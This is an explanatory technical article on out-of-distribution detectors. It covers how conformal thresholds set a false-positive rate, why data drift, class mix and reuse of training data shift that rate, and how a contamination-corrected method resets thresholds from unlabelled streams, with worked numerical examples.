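# Out-of-distribution detectors under drift: how fixed thresholds lose their false-positive rate, and how to reset them without labels

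## What an out-of-distribution detector's threshold promises

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that a machine-learning system was not built to handle. For example, a classifier that sorts animal photographs by species will also assign a species to a photograph of a car, because it can output only species names. An OOD detector runs beside the classifier and flags the car so that someone can handle it differently. Inputs that the system was built to handle are called in-distribution (ID) inputs, and all others are called OOD inputs, or outliers.

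Nearly all detectors give each input a score that rises as the input looks stranger, and flag every input whose score exceeds a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold so that a chosen share of ID inputs, say 10%, is flagged by mistake. This chosen share is the nominal level, α, and the share of ID inputs the detector actually flags is its false-positive rate (FPR). The threshold is based on old data, so if ID inputs change afterwards (a hospital buys a new scanner, or a shop gains customers abroad), the FPR changes too. This often goes unnoticed because nobody has checked which of the flagged inputs were ID. Researchers have proposed ways to reset the threshold using new, unlabelled inputs, and have proved limits on what any such method can do. Both the methods and the limits build on what a threshold guarantees when nothing has changed.

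### Two scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, computed their score from the classifier's output. The network computes a number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, giving positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability. If one photograph's logits for dog, fox and deer are 4, 1 and 0, its maximum softmax probability is 0.94. If a second photograph's logits are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, it is 0.51. Subtracting this probability from 1 gives a score that rises as inputs get stranger, which is 0.06 for the first photograph and 0.49 for the second.

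These probabilities shouldn't be taken at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top prediction an average probability of 91%. The ordering of the probabilities was still informative, because a randomly chosen real digit got a higher probability than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

The other score measures distance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, compute it like this:

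1. Run every training image through the network and store the activations of the layer just before the output, a list of 512 numbers in their smaller experiments.
2. Divide each list by its length as a vector, so that all the stored vectors have length 1.
3. Do the same for the new input.
4. Compute the straight-line distance from the new vector to every stored one, and sort the distances.
5. Take the k-th smallest as the score.

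They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Because the distance is measured to the 50th neighbour, a single stray training image close to a strange input cannot make that input look ordinary.

Many other scores exist. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 detection methods in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that none was best on every dataset. The choice of score hardly matters for setting a threshold, because the procedure is the same for any score.

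### From scores to a threshold

Suppose twenty ID photographs, none of which the network saw in training, get these scores, in order:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.24, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.55, 0.71

For α = 10%, the engineer sets the threshold at the (1−α) quantile, the value with 90% of the scores at or below it. That is the 18th of the twenty scores, 0.42. The detector will flag anything above 0.42, which includes two of the twenty photographs, or 10%. With α = 5%, the threshold would rise to 0.55 and only one photograph would exceed it, but the detector would then miss any outlier scoring between 0.42 and 0.55. The calculation uses no outliers, which Sun and colleagues count as an advantage because engineers rarely know beforehand what kinds of outlier will turn up.

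The 10% describes the twenty photographs already in hand. The engineer cares about the twenty-first, and for that one the plain quantile is slightly too generous. A conformal p-value corrects it. In the form that Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give for scores where larger means stranger, it is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as large as the new one) / (m + 1)

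where m is the number of reference scores, here twenty. The detector flags the input if p ≤ α. A new photograph scoring 0.60 has one reference score above it (0.71), so p = 2/21, about 0.095, and the detector flags it at α = 10%. A photograph scoring 0.50 has two above it, so p = 3/21, about 0.143, and passes. The plain quantile rule would have flagged both. Apart from the two added ones, p is simply the FPR that the reference set would show if the threshold sat exactly at the new score, a link that Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, spell out.

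The guarantee rests on exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the 21 photographs are exchangeable, the score of the twenty-first is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. Its p-value is at most 0.10 only if its score ranks highest or second highest, which has probability 2/21, or 9.5%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that, in general, the p-value of an ID input is equally likely to be any of the values 1/(m+1), 2/(m+1), and so on up to 1, provided there are no ties. The probability that p ≤ α is therefore at most α, and ties can only lower it.

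By the same counting, the plain quantile's false-positive rate is too high. A new ID score exceeds 0.42 whenever it ranks among the top three of 21, which happens 14.3% of the time instead of 10%. With a thousand reference scores, the difference is negligible (10.09% for the plain quantile and 9.99% for the conformal rule). With only twenty, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so at α = 4% the detector could never flag anything.

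Several qualifications belong to the promise:

- It holds on average over possible reference sets, since any single set puts the threshold a little too high or too low.
- The reference inputs must be separate from those that shaped the score. In the nearest-neighbour method a training image finds itself in the store at distance zero, so training images would get lower scores than new images of the same kind, and the threshold would come out too low.
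- It covers ID inputs only. A "score" that was just a random number would keep its FPR at 10% perfectly well, and would also catch only 10% of outliers. How many outliers the detector catches depends on the score.
- It requires the new ID inputs to be exchangeable with the reference set, and this is the condition that change over time destroys.

### False positives and calibration: two words with two meanings each

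Different OOD papers use "FPR" in opposite senses. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID inputs as the positive class, others OOD inputs, and some do not say which. Two published FPR@95 figures can therefore measure different things.

Sun and colleagues treat ID as the positive class, so their "FPR95" is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, they report an average FPR95 of 57.67% for the maximum softmax probability and 29.15% for the nearest-neighbour distance. Both detectors flag 5% of ID inputs by construction, but the first catches about 42% of outliers and the second about 71%. Readers used to treating outliers as the positive class could mistake the FPR95 figures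 for false-alarm rates.

From here on, a false positive is an ID input flagged as OOD, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of OOD inputs flagged. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint on detectors that adjust themselves to unlabelled data, uses the terms this way. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) uses them the other way round, so its false positives are OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag.

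| Source | What its "FPR" counts | How the threshold is set | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Outliers accepted | 95% of ID inputs pass | 1 − TPR, at an FPR of 5% |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Outliers accepted | At most 5% of outliers pass | 1 − TPR |
| Zhang and colleagues | ID inputs flagged | Detector catches 95% of outliers | FPR, at a TPR of 95% |
| Balachandran | ID inputs flagged | Aim is to flag 10% of ID inputs | FPR, with α = 10% |

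"Calibration" also has two meanings. In much of machine learning, it concerns confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if, for example, about 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 are right. They found the deep networks of the time badly overconfident. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, later reported that the most recent image classifiers were among the best calibrated.

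Calibrating an OOD detector means setting its threshold so that the FPR is α. This is different from calibrating a classifier's confidence values, and neither implies the other. Conformal p-values use only the ranking of the scores, so a threshold can give the right FPR even if the classifier is overconfident. An old threshold can also give the wrong FPR when the classifier's confidence values are well calibrated.

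### Who pays for false positives

The harm a false positive does depends on what happens to a flagged input. Often a person reviews it. Bates and colleagues give the example of a bank, where someone has to check a suspicious transaction by hand and perhaps call the customer. In the system that Vishwakarma and colleagues designed, a human expert examines every brain scan the detector flags, so each ordinary scan flagged by mistake takes up an expert's time. Other systems refuse to answer, on the principle, stated by Sun and colleagues, that a model should make no prediction for an OOD input. A false positive then leaves a user with no answer to a normal request. Still other systems switch to a fallback, which a false positive triggers needlessly. Guo and colleagues, writing about low-confidence predictions in general, give the examples of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors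 for braking and a diagnosis that passes to a doctor.

When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even if the FPR stays at α. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are outliers, and its detector has a TPR of 90%. At an FPR of 10%, it raises 90 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so 92% of all alarms are false. (This share is the false discovery rate, and controlling it takes further procedures on top of the p-values.) If the FPR rises to 20%, reviewers face 2,070 alarms a day instead of 1,080, with no additional outliers among them. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many false alarms stop trusting the system.

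Vishwakarma and colleagues think that in medicine, missing an outlier is worse than a false alarm, and they would rather send a doubtful scan to an expert than let the model label it. But they also point out that sending everything to the expert would defeat the purpose of having a model. The nominal false-positive rate is in effect a limit on needless work, and whoever set it at 10% presumably did not mean to accept 20%.

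### A new camera, or a new kind of object

Say a nature reserve runs the animal classifier on photographs from a camera beside a path. The staff replace the camera, and the new lens is softer. Deer and foxes come out blurrier than those in the reference set, so their scores go up and more of them cross the threshold. This is drift, because the inputs have changed but are still ID, and it raises the FPR. Suppose instead that the old camera stays and cars begin to use the path. The animals' scores don't change, so the FPR is still 10%, but the stream of photographs now contains outliers. If someone later resets the threshold from that stream, the share of cars in it is the contamination, π.

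The staff cannot always tell from the number of alarms which of these has happened. If drift from the new camera pushes the FPR to 19%, the detector wrongly flags 190 of 1,000 animal photographs. If instead 100 of the 1,000 photographs show cars and the detector catches every one, it flags those 100 and 90 of the 900 animals, which is also 190. The staff should raise the threshold if the camera has changed, but leave it alone if cars have appeared.

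OOD researchers call a change in how familiar things look a covariate shift, and the appearance of new classes a semantic shift. Existing scores react to both. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested detectors on corrupted and restyled pictures of familiar classes, and every one responded to the change in appearance. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods with near-perfect results on a classic benchmark did far worse when the test included altered images that still counted as ID. A score built to pick up covariate shift alone almost solved the classic benchmark, which suggests that detectors could do well on it by picking up a change of style.

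Where to draw the line between ID and OOD is partly a choice. Zhang and colleagues define an OOD distribution as one that puts its probability where the reference distribution has practically none. Taken literally, this makes blurry dogs OOD whenever the reference data contained no blurry dogs. They avoid that result by counting a picture as ID if its true label is one of the classifier's categories, so a blurry dog is ID if "dog" is a category. Earlier work had counted all such altered images as OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a third position, failure detection, which treats an altered image as ID only if the classifier gets it right. If the classifier takes a blurry dog for a fox, flagging the picture is a false positive under the label rule but a success under failure detection, so the same flags give a lower FPR under failure detection. Work on resetting thresholds after drift mostly follows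 the label rule, and treats inputs as ID as long as they remain the kind of thing the system is meant to handle.

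## Theory of why a fixed threshold loses its false-positive rate

An engineer chooses a threshold from old ID scores, and the detector then applies it to new ones. Let F_old(x) be the share of old ID scores at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share for current ID scores. (Statisticians call such a function a cumulative distribution function, or CDF.) The engineer picks the threshold τ at which F_old(τ) = 1 − α, written τ = F_old⁻¹(1 − α). Current ID inputs exceed it at the rate

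realised FPR = 1 − F_new(τ) = 1 − F_new(F_old⁻¹(1 − α))

If the two CDFs are the same, the realised FPR equals α. Otherwise the error, realised FPR minus α, is F_old(τ) − F_new(τ), which depends only on the values of the two CDFs at τ. Suppose τ is 0.42. If a softer lens raises the scores of 9% of the animal photographs from just below 0.42 to just above it, the FPR goes from 10% to 19%. If blur raises the scores of the clearest photographs from 0.02 to 0.10, the FPR doesn't change, because those scores are still below τ.

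The same formula appears in research on conformal prediction, where a method returns a set of candidate labels for each input. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true label is in the set. A label enters the set if its score is at or below a threshold, so coverage corresponds to 1 − FPR. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the coverage of an old threshold on new data as the new CDF evaluated at the old quantile. Results about lost coverage therefore also apply to detectors.

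### How far the rate can move

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. The event "the score exceeds τ" has probability α under the old ID score distribution and probability equal to the realised FPR under the new one, so the FPR can differ from α by at most the total variation distance between them. If that distance is 0.05, a nominal FPR of 10% can become anything from 5% to 15%, and a nominal FPR of 0.1% can rise to 5.1%, which is 51 times the nominal rate.

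*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a tighter limit, the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs. This distance covers only events of the form "the score is at most x", so it never exceeds the total variation distance.

Either distance is better measured on the scores than on the inputs. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) bound the loss of coverage for data with any joint distribution, using the total variation distance between the dataset and a copy in which the new point has swapped places with a reference point. They note that their proof needs only the distance between the scores, which can be much smaller. For example, sensor noise might differ enough between two cameras to identify which one took any given photograph. The distance measured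 on the images would then be 1, the largest possible, and the bound would be uninformative, even if the scores from the two cameras had almost the same distribution.

### A wider spread and a higher mean

Suppose old ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold for α = 10% is 1.28. If the standard deviation then grows to 1.5 while the mean stays at 0, the same threshold is only 1.28/1.5 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate rises to 19.6%.

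For comparison, suppose the spread stays at 1 and the mean rises by 0.43, which also takes 10% to 19.6%. The two kinds of drift agree at that threshold and part ways at stricter ones:

| Nominal level α | Realised FPR, spread up by half | Realised FPR, mean up by 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.6% | 19.6% |
| 1% | 6.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.4% |

When the spread grows, the FPR is about twice the nominal level in the first row, six times in the second and twenty times in the third. Strict thresholds lie far out in the tail, where a wider distribution has many times more mass than a narrow one. A shift of the mean also raises the FPR by a larger factor at strict thresholds, but only to about four times the nominal level at 0.1%. An engineer who checked the FPR only at 10% could not tell which drift had occurred, and would badly misjudge the FPR of a second threshold set at 0.1%.

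For the first column, the total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 0.194 and the Kolmogorov distance is 0.097. The actual error at α = 10% is 0.096, so the Kolmogorov bound is almost exact there. Total variation is twice as large because it also includes the extra mass in the lower tail, which triggers no alarms. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead bounds the error averaged over all values of α from 0 to 1. In this example that average is 0.063. It is a poor guide to the error at strict thresholds, because values of α below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range.

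### Small changes in many dimensions

A 50% increase in a standard deviation is a large drift. When a score sums contributions from hundreds of features, a far smaller change can shift the false-positive rate just as much.

Many detectors first whiten the features by subtracting the mean and applying a linear transformation that gives every dimension variance 1 and removes correlations between dimensions. If the score is the squared distance of a whitened vector from the centre, and the vector has 512 independent, normally distributed dimensions, then the score is a sum of 512 squares, each averaging 1. It follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 512 and standard deviation √(2 × 512) = 32, and its top 10% begins at about 553.4.

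If the variance in every dimension then grows by 2.6%, every squared distance also grows by 2.6%, and the mean rises by 13.3 to 525.3. The fraction of ID inputs above the threshold of 553.4 is now the fraction that was above 553.4/1.026 = 539.4 before, so the FPR rises from 10% to 19.4%. With a single dimension, the same growth in variance would raise the FPR to only 10.4%.

The difference arises because the score is a sum, so small increases in the features' variances add up in its mean. If each of p variances grows by a fraction c, the mean of the score rises by cp, while its standard deviation is √(2p). The rise is therefore c√(p/2) standard deviations, or 0.42 for c = 0.026 and p = 512. This shift raises the FPR at α = 1% to 2.9%, as in the right-hand column above.

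Balachandran's fixed thresholds flagged 1.94 times the nominal share of ID inputs. He attributes this to a change in variance in each whitened dimension, and reports that correcting for a shift in the mean recovered nothing. The illustration suggests that such a change could be too small to notice in any one dimension, but it isn't a model of his experiment. His score was a nearest-neighbour distance, and real features depend on one another even after whitening. That dependence spreads the squared distances more widely. If their standard deviation were 100 instead of 32, and their distribution roughly normal, the same 2.6% change in variance would raise the FPR only to about 13%.

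### A different mix of familiar classes

The distribution of ID scores can change when the mix of classes changes, even if each class looks the same. Say the detector flags 4% of deer and 22% of foxes, and two thirds of the animals on the path are deer. The overall FPR is 10%. If deer move away until two thirds of the animals are foxes, the FPR rises to 16% with the same camera and threshold.

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) showed this effect by varying the class mix for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The FPR changed by as little as about one percentage point, but according to the paper, even that can mean many extra alarms because most inputs are ID. For a system that receives 9,900 ID inputs a day, a one-point increase adds 99 false alarms a day.

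A separate threshold for each class removes this problem, because each class then has an FPR of 10% whatever the mix. It doesn't help when the scores within a class change. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) separates these two effects for groups of patients. Its bounds have one term for the difference between a group's scores and the pooled calibration scores, and another for the change in the group's scores between calibration and deployment. Neither pooled nor group-by-group calibration controls the second term. In the nature reserve, separate thresholds for deer and foxes would still work in a season with many foxes, but would be wrong after a change of lens.

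### Good ranking with a bad threshold

Benchmarks of OOD detectors usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) explains the AUROC as the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random ID input. A detector that always does so has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5.

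The AUROC doesn't depend on any particular threshold, so it can't be used to tell whether the one in use is out of date. If drift adds 0.43 to every score, ID and OOD alike, each pair keeps its order and the AUROC doesn't change. In the normal example, the FPR still rises from 10% to 19.6%. Drift that affects only ID inputs does lower the AUROC, but perhaps not by much. If the OOD scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the spread of the ID scores grows by half, the AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.952. That would still look good in a benchmark table, even though the number of false alarms has nearly doubled.

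The other standard benchmark figure, the FPR at a TPR of 95%, does use a threshold, but the evaluator picks a new one for each test. The figure shows how good a well-placed threshold could be, but it doesn't measure how well a threshold chosen earlier still performs.

### Too few false alarms

Drift can also push the FPR below α. Suppose the reserve's new camera is sharper than the old one and every score drops by 0.43. In the normal example, the FPR falls from 10% to 4.4%, which the staff will probably welcome because they have fewer animal photographs to check. But the cars' mean score also drops, from 3 to 2.57, so the share of cars that the detector misses rises from 4.3% to 9.8%.

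If only the animals' scores drop, the loss is harder to see because the detector catches as many cars as before. It misses 4.3% of cars at the old threshold, but lowering the threshold by 0.43 would bring the FPR back up to 10% and cut the share of missed cars to 1.6%.

A low alarm rate is weak evidence that a detector is working well. Excess false alarms create work that someone may complain about, but missed outliers go unnoticed until they do harm. In an extreme case that Balachandran calls a silent failure, a self-updating detector's FPR fell towards zero while its ability to rank outliers above normal inputs collapsed.

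### The luck of the reference set

Even before any drift, a threshold can have the wrong FPR, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove how large this error is for independent draws from one distribution, and the argument is short. Replace each ID score by the value of the true CDF at that score. If there are no ties, these values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution was. The threshold is one of the sorted reference scores, so its CDF value is one of m sorted uniform numbers. Such a number follows a known law, the Beta distribution. For the conformal rule, the true FPR given a particular reference set follows

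Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = (m + 1)α rounded down

For m = 1,000 and α = 10%, ℓ is 100. The distribution has a mean of 9.99% and a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points, so most reference sets of this size give a true FPR between 8% and 12%. For the twenty photographs in the earlier example, ℓ is 2 and the standard deviation is 6.3 percentage points. About 7% of reference sets that small would give a true FPR above 20%, even without drift.

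Novello and colleagues checked the formula on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with an additional set of more than 530,000 images. They split this set into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, computed p-values from each one at α = 10%, and measured the FPR on the remaining 520,000-plus images. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 FPRs had parameters very close to the predicted ones. For calibration sets of this size, the formula gives the FPR a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

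Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to choose a level stricter than α so that the true FPR is at most α with a chosen probability, rather than only on average. With a thousand reference scores, setting the threshold for an FPR of roughly 8.5% keeps the true FPR at or below 10% for about 95% of reference sets. This guarantee holds for independent draws, and they warn that exchangeability alone is not enough.

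Sampling error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of reference scores. The error from drift doesn't shrink, because more old data only gives a more precise estimate of the old distribution. It can also be much larger than sampling error. With a thousand reference scores, an FPR of 19.4% would be about ten standard deviations above the nominal 10%, so sampling error is not a believable explanation.

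### Scores on data the detector has already used

The remaining cause is setting the threshold on reference inputs that also helped to build the score. These inputs get lower scores than new inputs of the same kind, so the threshold is too low and the FPR is too high, even if the input distribution hasn't changed.

For whitening, the size of the effect follows from two classical results about normally distributed data. Suppose n points in p dimensions supply the mean and covariance for the whitening. The squared distances of those same points follow a scaled Beta distribution, which *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses to look for outliers. The squared distance of a fresh point follows a scaled F distribution, stated in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*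 (2026). Dividing the mean of the second by the mean of the first gives

(n + 1) / (n − p − 2)

With p = 512 and n = 20,000, the ratio is 1.026. Fresh points lie 2.6% farther out on average than the points used to fit the whitening, because the estimated covariance has adapted to random variation in its own sample. This gap is as large as the drift in the 512-dimensional illustration and raises the false-positive rate by as much, so a threshold with a nominal level of 10% flags about 20% of fresh ID inputs. With n = 50,000, the ratio is 1.010 and the same threshold flags about 14%. The effect disappears only when n is very large compared with p.

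Training the encoder, the network that produces the features, has a similar effect. A classifier trained for long enough tends to pull each class's features toward the class mean, which is called neural collapse. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) measured this by comparing the variance within classes with the variance between them. The collapse appeared on training data in many settings but not on test data, so a distance score will tend to be lower for training images than for new images of the same classes. Larger training sets weakened the collapse on training data and strengthened it on test data, so this gap should narrow with more training data.

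Some published detectors allow this error. *DSDE* (2024) sets the threshold at a quantile of the training inputs' scores. *Rainproof* (2022), a detector for text generators, uses the available training set to choose a threshold that at least 80% of ID inputs pass. It uses training data because OOD examples are not available, but held-out ID data would work equally well without OOD examples and would avoid reusing the training set.

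Held-out data also help tell the causes apart. Suppose an engineer set aside some ID inputs at calibration and used them neither to build the score nor to set the threshold. If the detector flags a fraction of them far above α, drift can't be responsible, since they come from the old distribution. If it flags about α of them but a much larger fraction of current ID inputs, the distribution has changed. The second comparison requires knowing which current inputs are ID.

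Balachandran obtained his figure of 1.94 by comparing training data with held-out test data, after fitting the whitening on the training data alone. He calls the difference drift, but benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 draw their training and test photographs from the same collection, so reuse of the training data may account for part of it, perhaps a large part. A reference set of held-out ID inputs would correct that part without resetting the threshold from new data.

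## Theory of resetting the threshold from the unlabelled stream

After real drift, the new threshold has to be set from current data. In a running system, those data are the stream of incoming inputs, which nobody has labelled as ID or OOD.

Resetting the threshold is hard only because the stream can contain outliers, and the engineer can't tell which scores belong to them. Without outliers, the engineer could set the threshold to the (1 − α) quantile of a window of recent scores. Since the FPR depends only on ID inputs, this threshold would have the right FPR for current inputs, apart from sampling error.

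### The plain stream quantile

Let π be the share of outliers in the stream. At any threshold, the share of the stream that the detector flags is

flagged share = (1 − π) × FPR + π × TPR

Putting the threshold at the stream's (1 − α) quantile makes the flagged share equal to α. Solving for the FPR gives

FPR = (α − π × TPR) / (1 − π)

The FPR is largest when the detector catches no outliers, so it is never above α/(1 − π). With α and π both at 10%, the limit is 11.1%. The FPR will usually be lower. Since α is a weighted average of the FPR and the TPR, the FPR can exceed α only if the detector flags outliers less often than it flags ID inputs.

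So even without any correction, the plain stream quantile nearly controls false positives. Its weakness is missed outliers. Suppose 1,000 photographs from the nature reserve include 200 cars, and every car scores higher than every animal. With α = 10%, the threshold lets the detector flag the 100 highest scores. All of these are cars, the other 100 cars pass, and the FPR is zero. A threshold just above the highest-scoring animal would have caught every car. In general, the flagged outliers can't outnumber the flagged inputs, so π × TPR ≤ α, or

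TPR ≤ α/π

The nominal level works as a budget of flags. Once outliers are more common than α, even a perfect ranking can't catch them all.

Niekurzak, Kozuch and colleagues (*When Normality Shifts*, 2026) tested the plain quantile on speech recordings. Their detector scores a recording by its distance from genuine speech, so genuine recordings are ID and synthetic voices are outliers. They mixed the two in known proportions, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the unlabelled mixture (α = 1%), and measured the FPR and TPR on other recordings. The last column shows a different rule, described below the table.

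| Synthetic share π | Ceiling α/π | TPR, stream quantile | FPR, stream quantile | TPR, median rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 70.7% | 1.18% | 66.7% |
| 1% | 100% | 53.0% | 0.52% | 65.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 17.2% | 0.13% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 9.2% | 0.07% | 57.1% |
| 25% | 4% | 3.6% | 0.05% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 2.0% | 0.02% | 4.7% |

At 5% contamination and above, the TPR is just below its ceiling. The detector ranks synthetic voices well, and they account for nearly all the flags.

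The median rule sets the threshold at the stream's median plus a multiple, fixed using old ID data, of its median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the scores from their median. Neither median moves much while outliers are a small minority, so the rule is not bound by the budget. But it gives the right FPR only if drift shifts or stretches the ID scores without changing the shape of their upper tail. If one camera in ten goes blurry, the median hardly moves, and the animals from that camera keep setting off alarms.

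The same team then tested a later dataset with unfamiliar voice generators and compressed audio. The old threshold flagged 20.2% of genuine recordings and 74.8% of synthetic ones. Resetting it brought the FPR back to about 1%, but the TPR fell to about 1.5%. A threshold set on known genuine recordings from the new dataset did no better, so the problem was how the detector ranked the recordings. The stream quantile kept the FPR near 1% whatever the share of synthetic voices, because at that threshold the detector flagged synthetic voices almost as rarely as genuine ones.

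### How CDC corrects the quantile

An engineer who knows π can keep the FPR at or below α for any kind of outlier by flagging a share α(1 − π) of the stream. Even if every flagged input is ID, the FPR is then α(1 − π)/(1 − π) = α. For α = 10% and π = 5%, the detector would flag 9.5% of the stream.

Certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), the method that Balachandran proposes, does this with an estimate of π. For a window of n scores, it works as follows:

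1. Compute the conformal p-value of each score against the stale reference set, the one collected before the drift.
2. Choose a cut-off λ, usually 0.5, and estimate the contamination as π̂ = 1 − #{p > λ} / (n(1 − λ)), where #{p > λ} is the number of p-values above λ.
3. Add a margin for sampling error, π̂_up = π̂ + √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) / (1 − λ), and limit the result to between 0 and 1. Here η is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.
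4. Set the threshold at the window's quantile of level 1 − α(1 − π̂_up) + ε_n, where ε_n = √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) + 1/n. If the level exceeds 1, flag nothing.
5. Use this threshold for later batches only, then refresh the window and repeat.

The estimate in step 2 is named after the statistician John Storey, and *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) lists it as one of two classical ways to estimate contamination. Without drift, half of the ID p-values exceed 0.5. Outliers tend to have high scores and therefore small p-values, so few of them exceed 0.5. If 47.5% of the window's p-values exceed 0.5, ID inputs make up about 0.475/0.5 = 95% of the window, and outliers make up the other 5%.

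Step 5 matters because the proof requires each batch to be independent of its threshold, and a batch used to help set its own threshold would not be.

### One window worked through

In this example, n = 4,000, α = 10%, η = 0.05 and λ = 0.5. The true contamination is 5%, and drift has raised the ID scores so that 40% of ID p-values exceed 0.5 instead of 50%. No outlier has a p-value above 0.5.

The share of all p-values above 0.5 is 0.95 × 0.40 = 38%, so π̂ = 1 − 0.38/0.5 = 0.24, almost five times the truth. The square root in steps 3 and 4 is 0.0215, so π̂_up is about 0.283 and ε_n about 0.022. CDC will flag 0.1 × (1 − 0.283) − 0.022, or about 5.0% of the stream. The reductions from 10% come in this order:

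| Level used | Share of the stream flagged |
|---|---|
| Plain stream quantile | 10.0% |
| Corrected for the true π, 5% | 9.5% |
| Corrected for the estimate, 24% | 7.6% |
| Corrected for the upper estimate, 28.3% | 7.2% |
| After subtracting ε_n | 5.0% |

Actual outliers account for only 0.5 of the five points lost. Drift that the estimate counts as contamination accounts for another 1.9, and the two sampling margins account for the remaining 2.6.

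If the detector then catches 60% of the outliers, the FPR is (5.0 − 3.0)/0.95, or 2.1%. If it catches none, the FPR is 5.3%. Both are well below the 10% that the engineer was willing to accept. In simulations, the method's mean FPR was 4.2%.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is short.

1. With probability at least 1 − η/2, the window's CDF is nowhere more than √(ln(2/η)/(2n)) above the CDF of the stream that produced it. This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. CDC raises the quantile level by slightly more than this amount, so the true flagged share is at most α(1 − π̂_up).
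2. Flagged ID inputs are part of all flagged inputs, so (1 − π) × FPR is at most the flagged share.
3. Hence FPR ≤ α(1 − π̂_up)/(1 − π), and this is at most α whenever π̂_up ≥ π.

The inequality holds for all thresholds simultaneously, which is necessary because CDC sets the quantile level from the same window whose quantile it then takes. The argument restricts the distribution of the outliers' scores only through the requirement that π̂_up is at least π.

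To meet that requirement, the margin in step 3 of the method must cover the sampling error in π̂. *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026) points out that conformal p-values depend on one another because they share a reference sample. Balachandran treats the reference set as fixed, which makes the p-values in the window independent. The margin then comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent bounded numbers strays from its mean. If π̂ is at least π on average, π̂_up falls below π with probability at most η/2. The whole guarantee therefore fails with probability at most η, or 5% in the example.

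The guarantee also assumes that the window contains independent draws from one distribution and that later inputs come from the same distribution. If ID scores keep drifting after the window closes, the FPR can exceed α by as much as the Kolmogorov distance between the ID score distribution in the window and the current one. A window of 4,000 inputs fills in under ten hours at 10,000 inputs a day, but takes forty days at 100 a day, by which time its oldest scores may be out of date.

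### Which way the estimate errs

Two quantities determine the average of π̂. Let d be the shortfall of ID p-values above λ, which is (1 − λ) minus the share actually there, and let h be the share of outliers with p-values above λ. Then, for a given reference set,

average of π̂ = π + ((1 − π)d − πh) / (1 − λ)

In the example d = 0.10 and h = 0, which gives 0.05 + 0.095/0.5 = 0.24.

Without drift, d is about zero and the estimate π̂ is too low on average, because outliers with high p-values look like ID inputs. CDC needs an estimate that is too high, which upward drift produces. As ID scores rise, the p-values of ID inputs fall and fewer exceed λ. The formula counts this shortfall as outliers, so π̂ rises and CDC flags fewer inputs.

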